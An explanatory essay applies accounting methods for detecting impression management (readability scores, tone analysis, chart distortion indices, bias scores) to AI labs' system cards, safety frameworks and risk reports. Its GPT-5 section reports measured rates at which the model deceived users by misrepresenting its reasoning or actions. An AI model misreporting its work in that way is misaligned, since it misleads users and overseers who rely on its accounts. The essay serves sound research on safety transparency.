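# Impression management in AI labs' safety disclosures, measured with the methods of sustainability reporting research

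## What do AI labs publish about safety, and why compare it with sustainability reporting?

Impression management means choosing what to report, and how to present it, so that readers see an organisation more favourably than the facts warrant. Accounting researchers have long studied it in company reports. *Impression management in financial and sustainability reporting*, by Ramassa, Bonollo and Ferrari, reviews 92 articles published between 1981 and 2025, over two thirds of them after 2010. The early work dealt with financial results, but much of the newer work deals with sustainability reports (also called corporate social responsibility, or CSR, reports), in which companies describe their own environmental and social performance.

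AI labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI now publish similar reports, in which they describe the dangers of their models, the tests they ran and the protections they put in place. Outsiders who want to know how safe a model is depend heavily on these reports.

### The documents

Labs make most of their safety disclosures in five kinds of document. A model card describes one model: its abilities, test results, risks and safeguards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the format in 2019. The developer writes the card for people who will use the model or build on it, and normally publishes it at launch or soon after. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the purpose as providing essential information, including known limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Some cards give little detail. *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, Google DeepMind's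 card for a newer model, has one paragraph on limitations and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more. Cards can also come late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments.

A system card covers a model together with the filters and other safeguards around it in the product people will use. The developer publishes it at launch, and its readers include customers, researchers and regulators. It tends to be much longer than a model card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a release on 9 November 2026, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) went through the accompanying system card part by part. The card has sections on biological and cyber threats, safeguards against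 misuse and alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend), as well as a capability report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Labs do not use the two labels consistently. For example, xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a "model card" in the introduction.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers with a framework. Anthropic's current one, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological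 weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has the same basic design, with capability levels, procedures for detecting when a model reaches them, and planned mitigations. Regulators, auditors and the public consult frameworks to learn what a developer has promised, and the EU and California now attach legal duties to them.

Anthropic began publishing a newer kind of document, the risk report, in February 2026 to assess the catastrophic risk from its models as a group, including some that it uses only internally. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. The August 2026 report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic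 details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Evaluators outside the labs can also write risk reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four companies took part.

Labs also publish changelogs, which list what they changed in a revised document. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of revisions to its framework on a web page, and several entries include a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change of wording. System cards can have changelogs too. Two days after Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it listed corrections to the card, including to several figures that had been labelled with the wrong model's name. Practice varies a good deal between labs. Zhu classifies how developers report framework revisions: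 in redlines, in itemised lists, in narrative announcements or not at all.

### What impression management is, and what it is hard to prove

The idea of impression management comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 described everyday conduct as a performance before an audience. Social psychologists developed it into the study of how people try to make a good impression on others, and accounting researchers then applied it to companies. Brennan and Merkl-Davies, in *Accounting Narratives and Impression Management*, call this "vertical borrowing" because it applies a theory about individuals to organisations. *Self-Presentation Theory* (Bahar, 2024) notes that Goffman's theory concerns individuals and teams. It is harder to apply to organisations because an individual can intend to mislead, while a long system card has many contributors and may end up slanted without anyone having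 planned it.

In psychology, impression management also includes accurate self-presentation. Accounting researchers mostly use the term for presentation that distorts, and they have sorted the techniques into seven categories, including hard-to-read prose and flattering comparisons. Brennan and Merkl-Davies give the example of the letter to shareholders in the 2000 annual report of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed soon afterwards. Enron's managers announced "record" net income of $1.3 billion, a figure that did not appear in the audited income statement. It came from an unaudited line of $1,266 million that left out items the company regarded as affecting comparability.

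Enron is an easy case, because readers could set the letter beside audited accounts. Most favourable reporting is more ambiguous, and Merkl-Davies and Brennan (2011), in *A conceptual framework of impression management*, argued for looking beyond the economist's picture of the opportunistic manager. The resulting literature has four rival explanations for a favourable text:

- Opportunism: managers know more than their readers and exploit the difference. This is impression management in the strict sense.
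- Useful extra information: managers add commentary because it helps readers to judge the company, and the commentary happens to be positive.
- Overconfidence, or hubris: managers believe their own flattering account, so they deceive themselves first.
- After-the-fact sense-making: managers have to explain events that have already happened, and they assign causes in retrospect.

A disclosure from Anthropic shows how hard it is to choose among these explanations. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its own framework. It wrote that the delay had let its teams refine their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, "resulting in higher-quality evaluations", and it lengthened the interval to six months. The company might have written this to make a missed deadline look like a virtue, or because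 its teams really had used the three days to improve the tests. It might also have overrated the improvement, or the writer might have chosen the explanation that seemed most sensible afterwards. A researcher cannot tell which is true from the published sentence, or from any pattern in a text alone, however regular, though internal messages from before the deadline might settle the matter.

According to Brennan and Merkl-Davies, statistical studies that tested opportunism against useful information as explanations have tended to favour opportunism. But Merkl-Davies, Brennan and McLeay (2011), in *Impression management and retrospective sense-making in corporate narratives*, found that managers of large firms used chairmen's statements to give a favourable picture that was accurate in the sense that it agreed with the annual report as a whole. Ramassa and colleagues, drawing on a much longer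 run of studies, describe the evidence on how company performance relates to impression management as mixed and call for better ways of measuring deceptive intent. The cautious reading is that slanted reporting is common but its motive usually has to be inferred.

### Who has reason to disclose?

Suppose one lab publishes far more about safety than another. Two established theories draw opposite conclusions from this.

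According to voluntary disclosure theory, which grew out of work in information economics by Robert Verrecchia in 1983 and Ronald Dye in 1985, good performers disclose more because they gain from being distinguished from bad ones. Suppose a firm's true performance *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a truthful report costs the firm *c*. Readers value a reporting firm at *x* and a silent firm at the average performance of all silent firms. If only firms above some threshold *t* report, that average is *t*/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well by reporting or staying silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, every firm above 0.2 reports. With no cost, every firm reports except possibly the very worst, because any firm better than the silent average gains by reporting, which lowers the average for those still silent.

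Dye added that firms can stay silent because readers may not know whether they have any information to disclose. If a system card contains no result for a dangerous capability, the lab may have withheld a bad result or may never have run the test. Because readers can't tell which, they cannot punish the silence as severely as the simple model implies.

The argument also assumes that reports are truthful, or at least hard to fake. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), a study of companies that exaggerate their use of AI, argues that with generative AI, producing polished technical prose takes almost no effort, whatever the company's ability. A weak performer can then write the same paragraphs as a strong one. The theory's prediction should therefore hold best for the parts of a report that outsiders can check.

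Under legitimacy theory, organisations depend on a general belief that their conduct is acceptable by the norms of their society, and a scandal or accident can destroy that belief. Threatened or poorly performing firms therefore disclose more, because they have the most to explain. One company's disaster can also endanger the standing of its whole industry, and Brennan and Merkl-Davies give BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples. Firms may respond by changing what they do, or they may respond symbolically by offering excuses and apologies, appointing a watchdog, or adopting procedures that look right but leave daily practice unchanged. Researchers call this last response decoupling.

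Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 fits either theory. The company disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". On the voluntary disclosure view, a lab can risk such candour when it is confident in its wider record. On the legitimacy view, the disclosure could be a selective confession. The sociologist Mark Suchman observed in 1995 that organisations under pressure admit a limited fault to protect the organisation as a whole. The disclosure is specific and embarrassing enough to take seriously, but it does not show which faults, if any, the company left out. Deciding between the theories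 requires a measure of each lab's safety practice that does not come from the lab's own account.

### How far the comparison holds

The two fields already share related vocabulary. The American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in the 1980s to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet while saving money on laundry. In 2022, writers on online AI safety forums adapted the word into "safetywashing", which means creating an appearance of safety that the underlying practice does not support. Some researchers have since used "safetywashing" more narrowly, to mean presenting a gain in an AI system's general ability as progress on safety. "AI washing" is a different term, which means overstating how much AI a product contains.

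Companies write both kinds of report about themselves, mostly in prose, and readers struggle to compare one company with another. Ramassa and colleagues describe sustainability reports as dominated by narrative, lightly regulated and difficult to compare across firms. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found much the same in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Nearly all the models (99.6%) had a card, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and those often held general warnings with no account of how anyone had tested the model. How much a card contained depended on who had written it, while the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Anyone can download and modify these models, so the figures do not carry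 over directly to the long system cards of the leading labs.

Outside checking is weak in both fields, and weaker in AI. Auditors examine the financial statements in a company's annual report and at most check that the surrounding narrative is consistent with them. A system card has no audited section against which to check its narrative. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) makes a related contrast, noting that environmental indicators and third-party audits give critics of greenwashing at least some means of verification. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate financial statements, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

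METR (2026) published an external review of the section on the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic's framework requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version has significant redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request a review in other cases.

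Other differences make the accounting methods harder to transfer. Researchers can often sample hundreds of firms' sustainability reports, but there are very few AI labs. Zhu used every public framework from twelve developers and had only eight pairs of versions to test whether the form of a changelog matters. That was too few to distinguish a difference of eight percentage points from chance. Labs also publish more often. Companies usually issue sustainability reports once a year, while Anthropic released system cards for successive versions of its top models on 9 June and 1 September 2026 and launched the next version ten weeks later. It also put five versions of its framework into effect between late February and early July. A researcher who compares documents only from one year to the next will miss most of the changes.

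Safety also has no agreed unit of measurement. An environmental researcher can often compare a company's words with the tonnes of a pollutant it emits. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached one of the company's own capability thresholds, and that doing so needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". So if a lab's description of its safety disagrees with an outsider's estimate, the estimate may be wrong.

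Labs also have better reasons for secrecy than most companies. A full account of how a model failed a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic lists public safety among its grounds for redaction, along with legal duties, privacy and intellectual property, and Brundage and colleagues agree that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. A gap in a safety report is therefore weaker evidence of impression management than a gap in a sustainability report. But a lab could use the same grounds to justify an omission that merely spares it embarrassment, and "confidential business information" is a broad category. Anthropic commits to disclosing that each redaction exists, which helps a little. For example, the contents page of its first risk report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". A statement from an outsider who has seen the missing material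 is more useful. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies' redactions to its own risk report had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

No published study appears to have applied the full set of accounting measures to the system cards of the leading labs. Zhu's method comes closest, but the study covers frameworks and deliberately excludes system cards. Chae and colleagues count safety-related keywords in the cards of open-weight models. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on a personal website, traces safety claims to their evidence in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but doesn't measure tone or readability. The evidence on labs therefore comes from partial studies, and any calculations below that apply accounting measures to a lab's text are there to illustrate the method.

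## How is impression management turned into something that can be counted?

Researchers count features of a report that could create a favourable impression, because they can't count the impression directly. Merkl-Davies and Brennan (2007) reviewed the accounting studies of the time in *Discretionary Disclosure Strategies in Corporate Narratives* and sorted these features into seven strategies. Managers can obscure bad news by making the text hard to read or by using persuasive language. They can emphasise good news through their choice of themes, layout, comparisons and numbers. They can also take credit for good results and blame outside causes for bad ones, which researchers call attribution. The last column of the table gives an invented example of each strategy in a system card.

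| Strategy | What researchers examine in a company report | What it could look like in a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Length of words and sentences | The card is easy to read until it reaches a failed test, which it covers in long sentences full of undefined terms |
| Persuasive language | Rhetorical devices, such as emphatic words | The lab calls its testing "rigorous" but does not explain who tested what |
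| Visual and structural emphasis | Order, headings, type, colour and repetition | Improvements appear in the opening summary, and a decline appears only in an appendix |
| Choice of themes | Positive and negative keywords or topics | Ten pages cover the safeguards, and two paragraphs cover the attacks that got past them |
| Performance comparisons | The earlier year or other yardstick | The lab compares its model with a different older model on each test |
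| Choice of numbers | Which of several available figures appears | The lab gives the failure rate for everyday requests and leaves out the higher rate for difficult ones |
| Attribution | The causes given for good and bad results | The lab credits an improvement to its new training method and puts a decline down to chance |

One sentence can combine several strategies. Brennan and Merkl-Davies cite a press release announcing that a company's trading profit was up 19.2% to £373.2 million. The audited accounts contained ten profit figures, and this was the second largest. The largest had grown by only 16.8%, which may be why the company did not choose it.

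OpenAI had a similar choice when it launched its GPT-5 model in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often the model deceived users, meaning that it misrepresented its reasoning or what it had done. The rate was 17% on coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, 11% when its browsing tools were broken and 9% when an image was missing. The text of the launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), gives the 9% figure and a rate of 2.1% for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 did much better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all these measures, so the choice did not hide a decline. But a rate of 2.1% still gives readers a different impression of the model than 17% does.

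Which kind of number is better varies. OpenAI explains in a later system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, that it built one set of tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. Hard tests make progress easier to see, but representative tests better show what users are likely to encounter. Readers have less reason to be suspicious of a lab that publishes both.

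### Coding a document

Researchers turn a list of strategies into numbers through content analysis, which means sorting defined pieces of text into categories under written rules. They first choose the corpus, the set of documents to study. They should fix it before looking for bias, because otherwise it is tempting to collect the worst examples. For *Enhancement and Obfuscation Through the Use of Graphs in Sustainability Reports*, Cho, Michelon and Patten selected the 20 largest listed companies with a 2006 sustainability report in each of six countries.

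A corpus of lab documents also needs a rule about which version of each document to use. OpenAI posted its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and soon changed several of the benchmark figures, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Some of the changes raised Astra's scores and lowered those of Anthropic's models. Two researchers who saved the page a day apart could have reached different results from what looked like the same document.

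The researcher then chooses the unit of coding, the item that receives one label. It may be a word, a sentence, a claim or a chart. In Zhu's study of safety frameworks, it is a material change between two versions. Sentences are easy to identify but can contain both good and bad news. In one sentence of the GPT-5 card, for example, OpenAI wrote that one of its models did worse than its predecessor in several areas and better in others. A coder working by the sentence has to label it good, bad or mixed, whereas a coder working by the claim can label the two results separately.

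The codebook defines the categories and sets rules for hard cases in advance. Cho and colleagues counted a rise in recycling as favourable and a rise in greenhouse gas emissions as unfavourable. Results in system cards are harder to classify. A higher refusal rate is favourable for dangerous requests but unfavourable for harmless ones. If a model finds more security flaws in software than its predecessor did, that could count as a useful ability or as a risk, so the codebook needs a rule for it.

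At least two coders then label the same material without consulting each other. They normally practise on other documents first, and the researcher revises the codebook where they have trouble applying it. Hiding the company's name when possible also helps, since a coder who distrusts a lab may read an ambiguous sentence as evasive.

### Do the coders agree?

Inter-coder reliability is the extent to which independent coders agree beyond chance. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders label 100 sentences as favourable or unfavourable. They label the same 85 favourable and the same 5 unfavourable, and disagree on the other 10. They agree on 90% of the sentences, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because both coders label most sentences favourable.

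Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The coders used 180 "favourable" labels and 20 "unfavourable" ones in total. About 18% of pairs drawn at random from these labels would differ. The coders differed on 10%, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.45.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means the coders disagreed more often than chance would predict. Researchers customarily want at least 0.800 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.800. The alpha for the two coders above falls well short despite their 90% agreement, so they would need a clearer codebook and another round of coding. Even a high alpha only shows that coders can apply the rules consistently, and they may still be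 counting the wrong thing.

Language models can now do the coding, with the prompt as the codebook, so a researcher can label every sentence in a corpus instead of a sample. But agreement means less than it does between human coders, because running the same model twice mainly tests whether its output is stable, and two models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Providers also update their models, so the researcher needs to record the exact version. Using a lab's model to grade that lab's own system card creates a conflict of interest. The usual safeguard is to have people code a random sample without seeing the model's labels, then calculate alpha between the people and the model.

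OpenAI faced this problem when it used a language model to find factual errors in GPT-5's answers. People checked the same claims independently and agreed with the model 75% of the time. If the only labels were factual and not factual, alpha would be at most about 0.5, because two coders would disagree by chance no more than about half the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the model tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. OpenAI may well be right, but alpha measures agreement and doesn't show which coder is correct, so someone has to settle the disputed cases, preferably someone outside the company being graded.

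### A single score for bias

Most studies measure one or two strategies at a time. In 2009 Niamh Brennan, Encarna Guillamon-Saorin and Aileen Pierce proposed a way to combine several of them in what Ramassa and colleagues call a holistic measure. Coders give favourable and unfavourable points to a text, and the researcher calculates:

Bias = (positive score − negative score) / (positive score + negative score)

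A document with 30 favourable points and 10 unfavourable ones has a bias of (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5. The scale runs from −1, where everything is unfavourable, to +1, where everything is favourable. In one example, a company reports that its pre-tax profit and dividend rose and its investment profit fell. That counts as two positive keywords and one negative, so the bias is about 0.33.

Dividing by the total lets a researcher compare a two-page summary with a 200-page card, but it hides how many points each text makes. Three good points and one bad one score 0.5, and so do 30 good points and 10 bad ones. More importantly, a positive score may be deserved. If a new model improved on 30 tests and declined on 10, an honest summary would score 0.5. The score is most useful for comparing two texts about the same facts. If the full results in a system card score 0 and its opening summary scores 0.5,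 the summary is more positive than the results it describes.

The codebook's rules can change the bias score substantially. In one passage of the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compared how well gpt-5-main, its model for everyday questions, and the older GPT-4o avoided producing prohibited content. It named two categories with statistically significant improvements, two with significant declines, and three with declines that it attributed to noise. Counting only the significant results gives a bias of 0, while counting all seven gives (2 − 5)/7, or about −0.43.

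But OpenAI also softened both of the significant declines. It noted that another model, o4-mini, had performed similarly on one, and it described the violations in the other as low in severity. If each of these remarks counts as a favourable point beside the four significant results, the bias becomes (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. All three rules are defensible, but they give the same passage both positive and negative scores. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the text could choose the sign of the result, so researchers have to write the codebook before they read the text.

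### Measuring charts

Charts are easier to measure than prose because researchers can settle most disagreements about them with a ruler. Merkl-Davies and Brennan left charts out of their 2007 review, but later researchers have treated them as a form of visual manipulation. A company can chart only the trends that make it look good (selection) or draw a trend out of proportion to the numbers (distortion).

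The older measure of distortion is the Graph Discrepancy Index, which Cho and colleagues trace to a 1983 book by Edward Tufte on the display of data:

GDI = (a/b − 1) × 100

In this formula, *a* is the percentage change shown in the chart and *b* is the percentage change in the data. Suppose a quantity rises from 40 to 44, and a chart shows this with bars of 4 cm and 6 cm. The data rose by 10% and the bars by 50%, so the index is (50/10 − 1) × 100 = 400. An accurate chart scores 0, and Tufte suggested treating a chart as materially distorted if it scores above 5 or below −5.

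The index has a weakness when the data hardly change, because it divides by a number close to zero. If the quantity rises from 40 to 40.4 and the bars from 4 cm to 4.2 cm, the result is again 400, although few readers would notice anything wrong. If the data do not change at all, the index has no value. In 2005 Mather, Mather and Ramsay proposed the Relative Graph Discrepancy instead:

RGD = (actual height of last bar − correct height) / correct height

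At the correct height, the last bar would be in proportion to the first. In the original example that height is 4.4 cm, so the RGD is (6 − 4.4)/4.4, or about 0.36. In the example with the tiny change, the RGD is about 0.04. The usual cut-off is 0.025 (2.5%), which roughly matches 5% on the older index.

A chart can have a large RGD without anyone meaning to mislead. If a lab plots scores of 70 and 75 on an axis that starts at 60, the second bar is 50% taller than the first, and the RGD is 0.4. Designers often cut the axis this way so that readers can see a small difference. The sign of the RGD also needs interpreting, because an exaggerated fall gives a negative value whether it makes the company look better, as with pollution, or worse, as with charitable giving.

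### What researchers have found in sustainability reports

In their six-country study, Cho and colleagues examined 1,634 charts that covered more than one year. Just over 70% showed a trend favourable to the company. The companies may have picked their best trends, or they may have been improving on most things. Cho and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no uniform measure of performance.

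Their evidence on distortion is harder to explain away. About 25% of the charts in British and American reports exceeded the 2.5% cut-off, compared with 37% in French and German reports and 41% in Italian and Spanish ones. Just over 60% of these materially distorted charts favoured the company, while smaller errors were almost as likely to hurt it as to help it. Careless drawing should produce errors in both directions whatever their size, so the lean among the larger errors suggests that carelessness was not the only cause. However, the statistical test treated every chart as independent, although the same people may have drawn all the charts in a report. The result is therefore probably less certain than the reported significance level implies.

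Jones (2011), in *The nature, use and impression management of graphs*, also found that companies heavily favoured good news over bad, both in the trends they chose to graph and in how they distorted them. The tendency was stronger in industries with a high environmental impact, especially mining and other extractive industries, which also used the most graphs. *Sustainability data distortions* (2024) examined 860 graphs in 58 Italian reports and again found distortion.

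It is less clear that companies with worse performance publish more misleading charts. *Impression management in sustainability reports* (Cho, Michelon and Patten, 2012) studied 77 American companies and found strong evidence that they selected favourable information to chart and moderate evidence that they distorted charts in their own favour. Companies with worse social performance showed more impression management in their charts on social topics. Impression management in environmental charts was not significantly related to environmental performance, so a misleading chart is a poor guide to how a company behaves.

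Experiments on readers have also had mixed results. In some, people formed better impressions of disclosures with images than of those without, but this doesn't show that distorted charts mislead readers. Vivien Beattie and Michael Jones concluded from an experiment published in 2002 that companies should keep distortion below 10% to avoid affecting readers' perceptions, a looser limit than Tufte's. Merkl-Davies and Brennan also record the view that professional investors learned long ago to ignore such techniques. Most chart studies examine only the documents and assume an effect on readers, but a chart that is inaccurate by the 5% test may not have misled anyone.

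### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI's livestream for GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 included charts with errors that viewers could see without measuring the bars. One chart showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that the bars for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were the same height, although the models scored 69.1% and 30.8%. Futurism's *Off the Charts* reported that the bar for a GPT-5 score of 52.8% was nearly twice as tall as the bar for o3's 69.1%.

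The chart measures were designed for trends over time, but the same arithmetic applies to a chart that compares models. With GPT-4o's bar as the baseline, o3's should have been 2.24 times as tall. The RGD is about −0.55, more than twenty times the usual cut-off. The error made GPT-5 look much further ahead of o3 than it was.

The other faulty chart showed deception rates on coding tasks. It labelled GPT-5's bar 50.0% and o3's 47.4%, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* described. Anyone measuring the chart that day would have found an RGD of about −0.68 and recorded a severe distortion in GPT-5's favour, because GPT-5's bar was far too short for its label.

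That conclusion would have been wrong. OpenAI later posted a corrected chart with a rate of 16.5%, which fits the original bars, and the system card it published on launch day gives 17%. With the right number, the RGD is close to zero. The error was in the label, and it made GPT-5 look more deceptive than OpenAI's tests had found. The index measures only the mismatch between a bar and its label, so a researcher needs another source to find out which is wrong.

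OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed tiredness, writing that staff had been working late and "human error got in the way", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. He added that the blog post and system card were accurate. The explanation is plausible, particularly as one of the two errors displayed a number that was damaging to OpenAI. Two charts are also too few to show a pattern. A researcher could look for one by measuring every chart from several years of lab launches and checking, as Cho and colleagues did, whether the larger errors tend to favour the company.

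The corrected SWE-bench chart also raised a question about the choice of numbers. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run the test on a fixed set of 477 tasks validated on its own systems, while the full test has 500. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1, and PC Gamer noted that some observers wondered whether OpenAI had dropped a few inconvenient tasks. GPT-5's score means it solved about 357 of the 477 tasks. If it had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full test would have been 71.4%, and if it had passed them all, 76.0%. The omission was therefore large enough to decide which company came out ahead, although the footnote allowed readers to work that out.

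## Do hard-to-read prose and an upbeat tone reveal poor performance?

Most of a safety report is prose, which gives writers more ways to soften bad news than charts do. Accounting researchers have tested two ways companies might do this. According to the obfuscation hypothesis, organisations with worse results write less readable reports, because difficult prose discourages readers from looking closely. Researchers also suspect that these organisations write more cheerfully than their results justify. Software can score readability and tone in thousands of documents, so there are many studies, but their results often disagree.

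### Measuring readability

The standard measure in accounting research is Robert Gunning's Fog index. Efretuei and Hussainey (2023), in *The Fog index in accounting research*, found 126 articles that mentioned it in leading accounting journals between 2008 and 2020. The formula is:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The score is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs. By one common scale, 12 to 14 is ideal, 14 to 18 is difficult and anything from 18 up is unreadable. Here is an invented passage from a system card:

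> In adversarial evaluations, the model gave prohibited information in a minority of multilingual conversations. Additional mitigations made these failures much less frequent but did not eliminate them.

And here is a plainer version:

> Testers tried to trick the model into giving prohibited information, and it sometimes did when they switched between languages. New filters made this much rarer but did not stop it.

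The original is one 30-word sentence, and 12 of its words (40%) have three or more syllables, so it scores 0.4 × (30 + 40) = 28. The rewrite also has 30 words, but it has three sentences and only three words that long (10%), so it scores 0.4 × (10 + 10) = 8.

The Flesch Reading Ease score uses sentence length too, but counts the syllables in every word, and a higher score means an easier text:

Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

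The original passage scores about −27 and the rewrite about 67. Technical and scientific articles usually score below 30. In 2017, Samuel Bonsall and colleagues proposed a newer measure, the Bog index, which comes from commercial writing software. It scores words by familiarity instead of length and penalises faults such as passive verbs. Efretuei and Hussainey found only three accounting studies that had used it.

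None of these formulas measures what a text means. "Our team worked very hard to make the model safe" has a Fog score of 4, better than either passage above, but it contains no information about the tests.

### Do worse performers write less readable reports?

In 2008 Feng Li found that companies with lower earnings published harder-to-read annual reports, and other researchers later looked for the same pattern in sustainability reports. *CSR Performance and the Readability of CSR Reports* (Wang, Hsieh and Sarkis, 2017) examined 331 reports by US public companies, using three readability formulas and two sets of outside ratings. Companies with better ratings published more readable reports. The link was stronger for social performance than for environmental performance.

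Gaia Melloni, Ariela Caglio and Paolo Perego reported similar results in 2017 for integrated reports, which combine financial and sustainability information. Companies with weak financial results published longer, less readable and more optimistic reports. Those with worse social performance published reports that were harder to read and contained less about sustainability.

Du and Yu (2020), in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Reports Convey Value Relevant Information?*, asked whether a report's readability predicts the company's later performance. They studied 1,258 reports from 262 large US companies, covering 2002 to 2014. When a company's report was easier to read than the previous year's, its social responsibility rating tended to be higher one and two years later, even after they controlled for its current rating.

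The effect is very small, however. By Du and Yu's estimates, a company that cut its Fog score by ten points, which would take a drastic rewrite, could expect its rating the next year to be 0.0044 higher on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about 3% of the ratings' standard deviation of 0.14. A researcher with over a thousand reports can detect such a link, but it doesn't help anyone judge a single report.

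Other studies have found no significant relation between readability and performance. In 1998 John Courtis tested profitability. Cho (2007), in *Organizational Legitimacy And The Strategic Use Of Accounting Information*, compared the readability of 221 large US companies' annual filings with their environmental performance. Cho also tested whether worse performers used more passive verbs to distance themselves from bad news, and found that they didn't.

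The Flesch formula may partly explain the null result on readability. Cho's scores ranged from 0 to 29 and averaged about 7, and 31 companies with no recorded environmental concerns scored exactly 0. Since the formula can produce negative numbers, the software probably cut the scores off at zero, which would have made it impossible to rank the least readable texts. Some companies with many environmental concerns scored relatively well. They averaged about 2,190 words each, in fairly short sentences, while those 31 companies averaged about 355 words, in longer sentences. The companies with many concerns may simply have had more to explain.

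*Impression Management in Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting* (Pombinho, Fialho and Dionísio, 2025) examines the letters that chief executives of 24 oil and gas companies wrote for sustainability and integrated reports from 2008 to 2021. The letters were very hard to read throughout the period, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the executives were hiding bad news. The letters became harder to read during the COVID-19 pandemic and when companies moved to a new version of a common reporting standard, but not during the financial crisis of 2008–09 or the debt crisis that followed. Readability also varied with company size, the length of the letter, the executive's age and the presence of women on the board.

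If nearly all the letters are hard to read, the cause could be concealment or the industry's technical habits. To distinguish between them, a researcher would have to check whether companies with more to hide wrote harder letters. A pandemic or a new reporting standard affects good and bad performers alike, so neither can show which explanation is right.

### Optimism and certainty

The best-known evidence that tone reveals poor environmental performance comes from Cho, Roberts and Patten (2010), in *The language of US corporate environmental disclosure*. They studied the environmental passages in 10-K reports, which US listed companies must file annually with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They hypothesized that worse environmental performers would write with more optimism and less certainty. According to Vettenranta (2017), in *What We Can Find Out From CEO Letters?*, 190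 companies met their criteria.

Cho's thesis contains an earlier version of the study and describes the method in detail. The 221 companies in that version all belonged to the S&P 500, a stock index of large US companies, and had written at least 100 words about the environment in their 2002 filings. The 100-word minimum excluded companies that had avoided bad news by writing little or nothing about the environment.

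DICTION, a program by Roderick Hart, scored the passages. It searches for about 10,000 words, grouped into 33 lists, and adjusts every text to a standard length of 500 words. For optimism, it adds words of praise, satisfaction and inspiration and subtracts words of blame, hardship and denial. For certainty, it adds words that express resolve or generality, such as "must" and "always", along with words for groups and a measure of repetition. It subtracts hesitant words, numbers, self-references and a measure of vocabulary variety.

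Cho measured each company's performance by the number of environmental concerns, from zero to five, that the rating firm KLD had recorded for it. According to *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, these concerns summarise past environmental performance fairly well.

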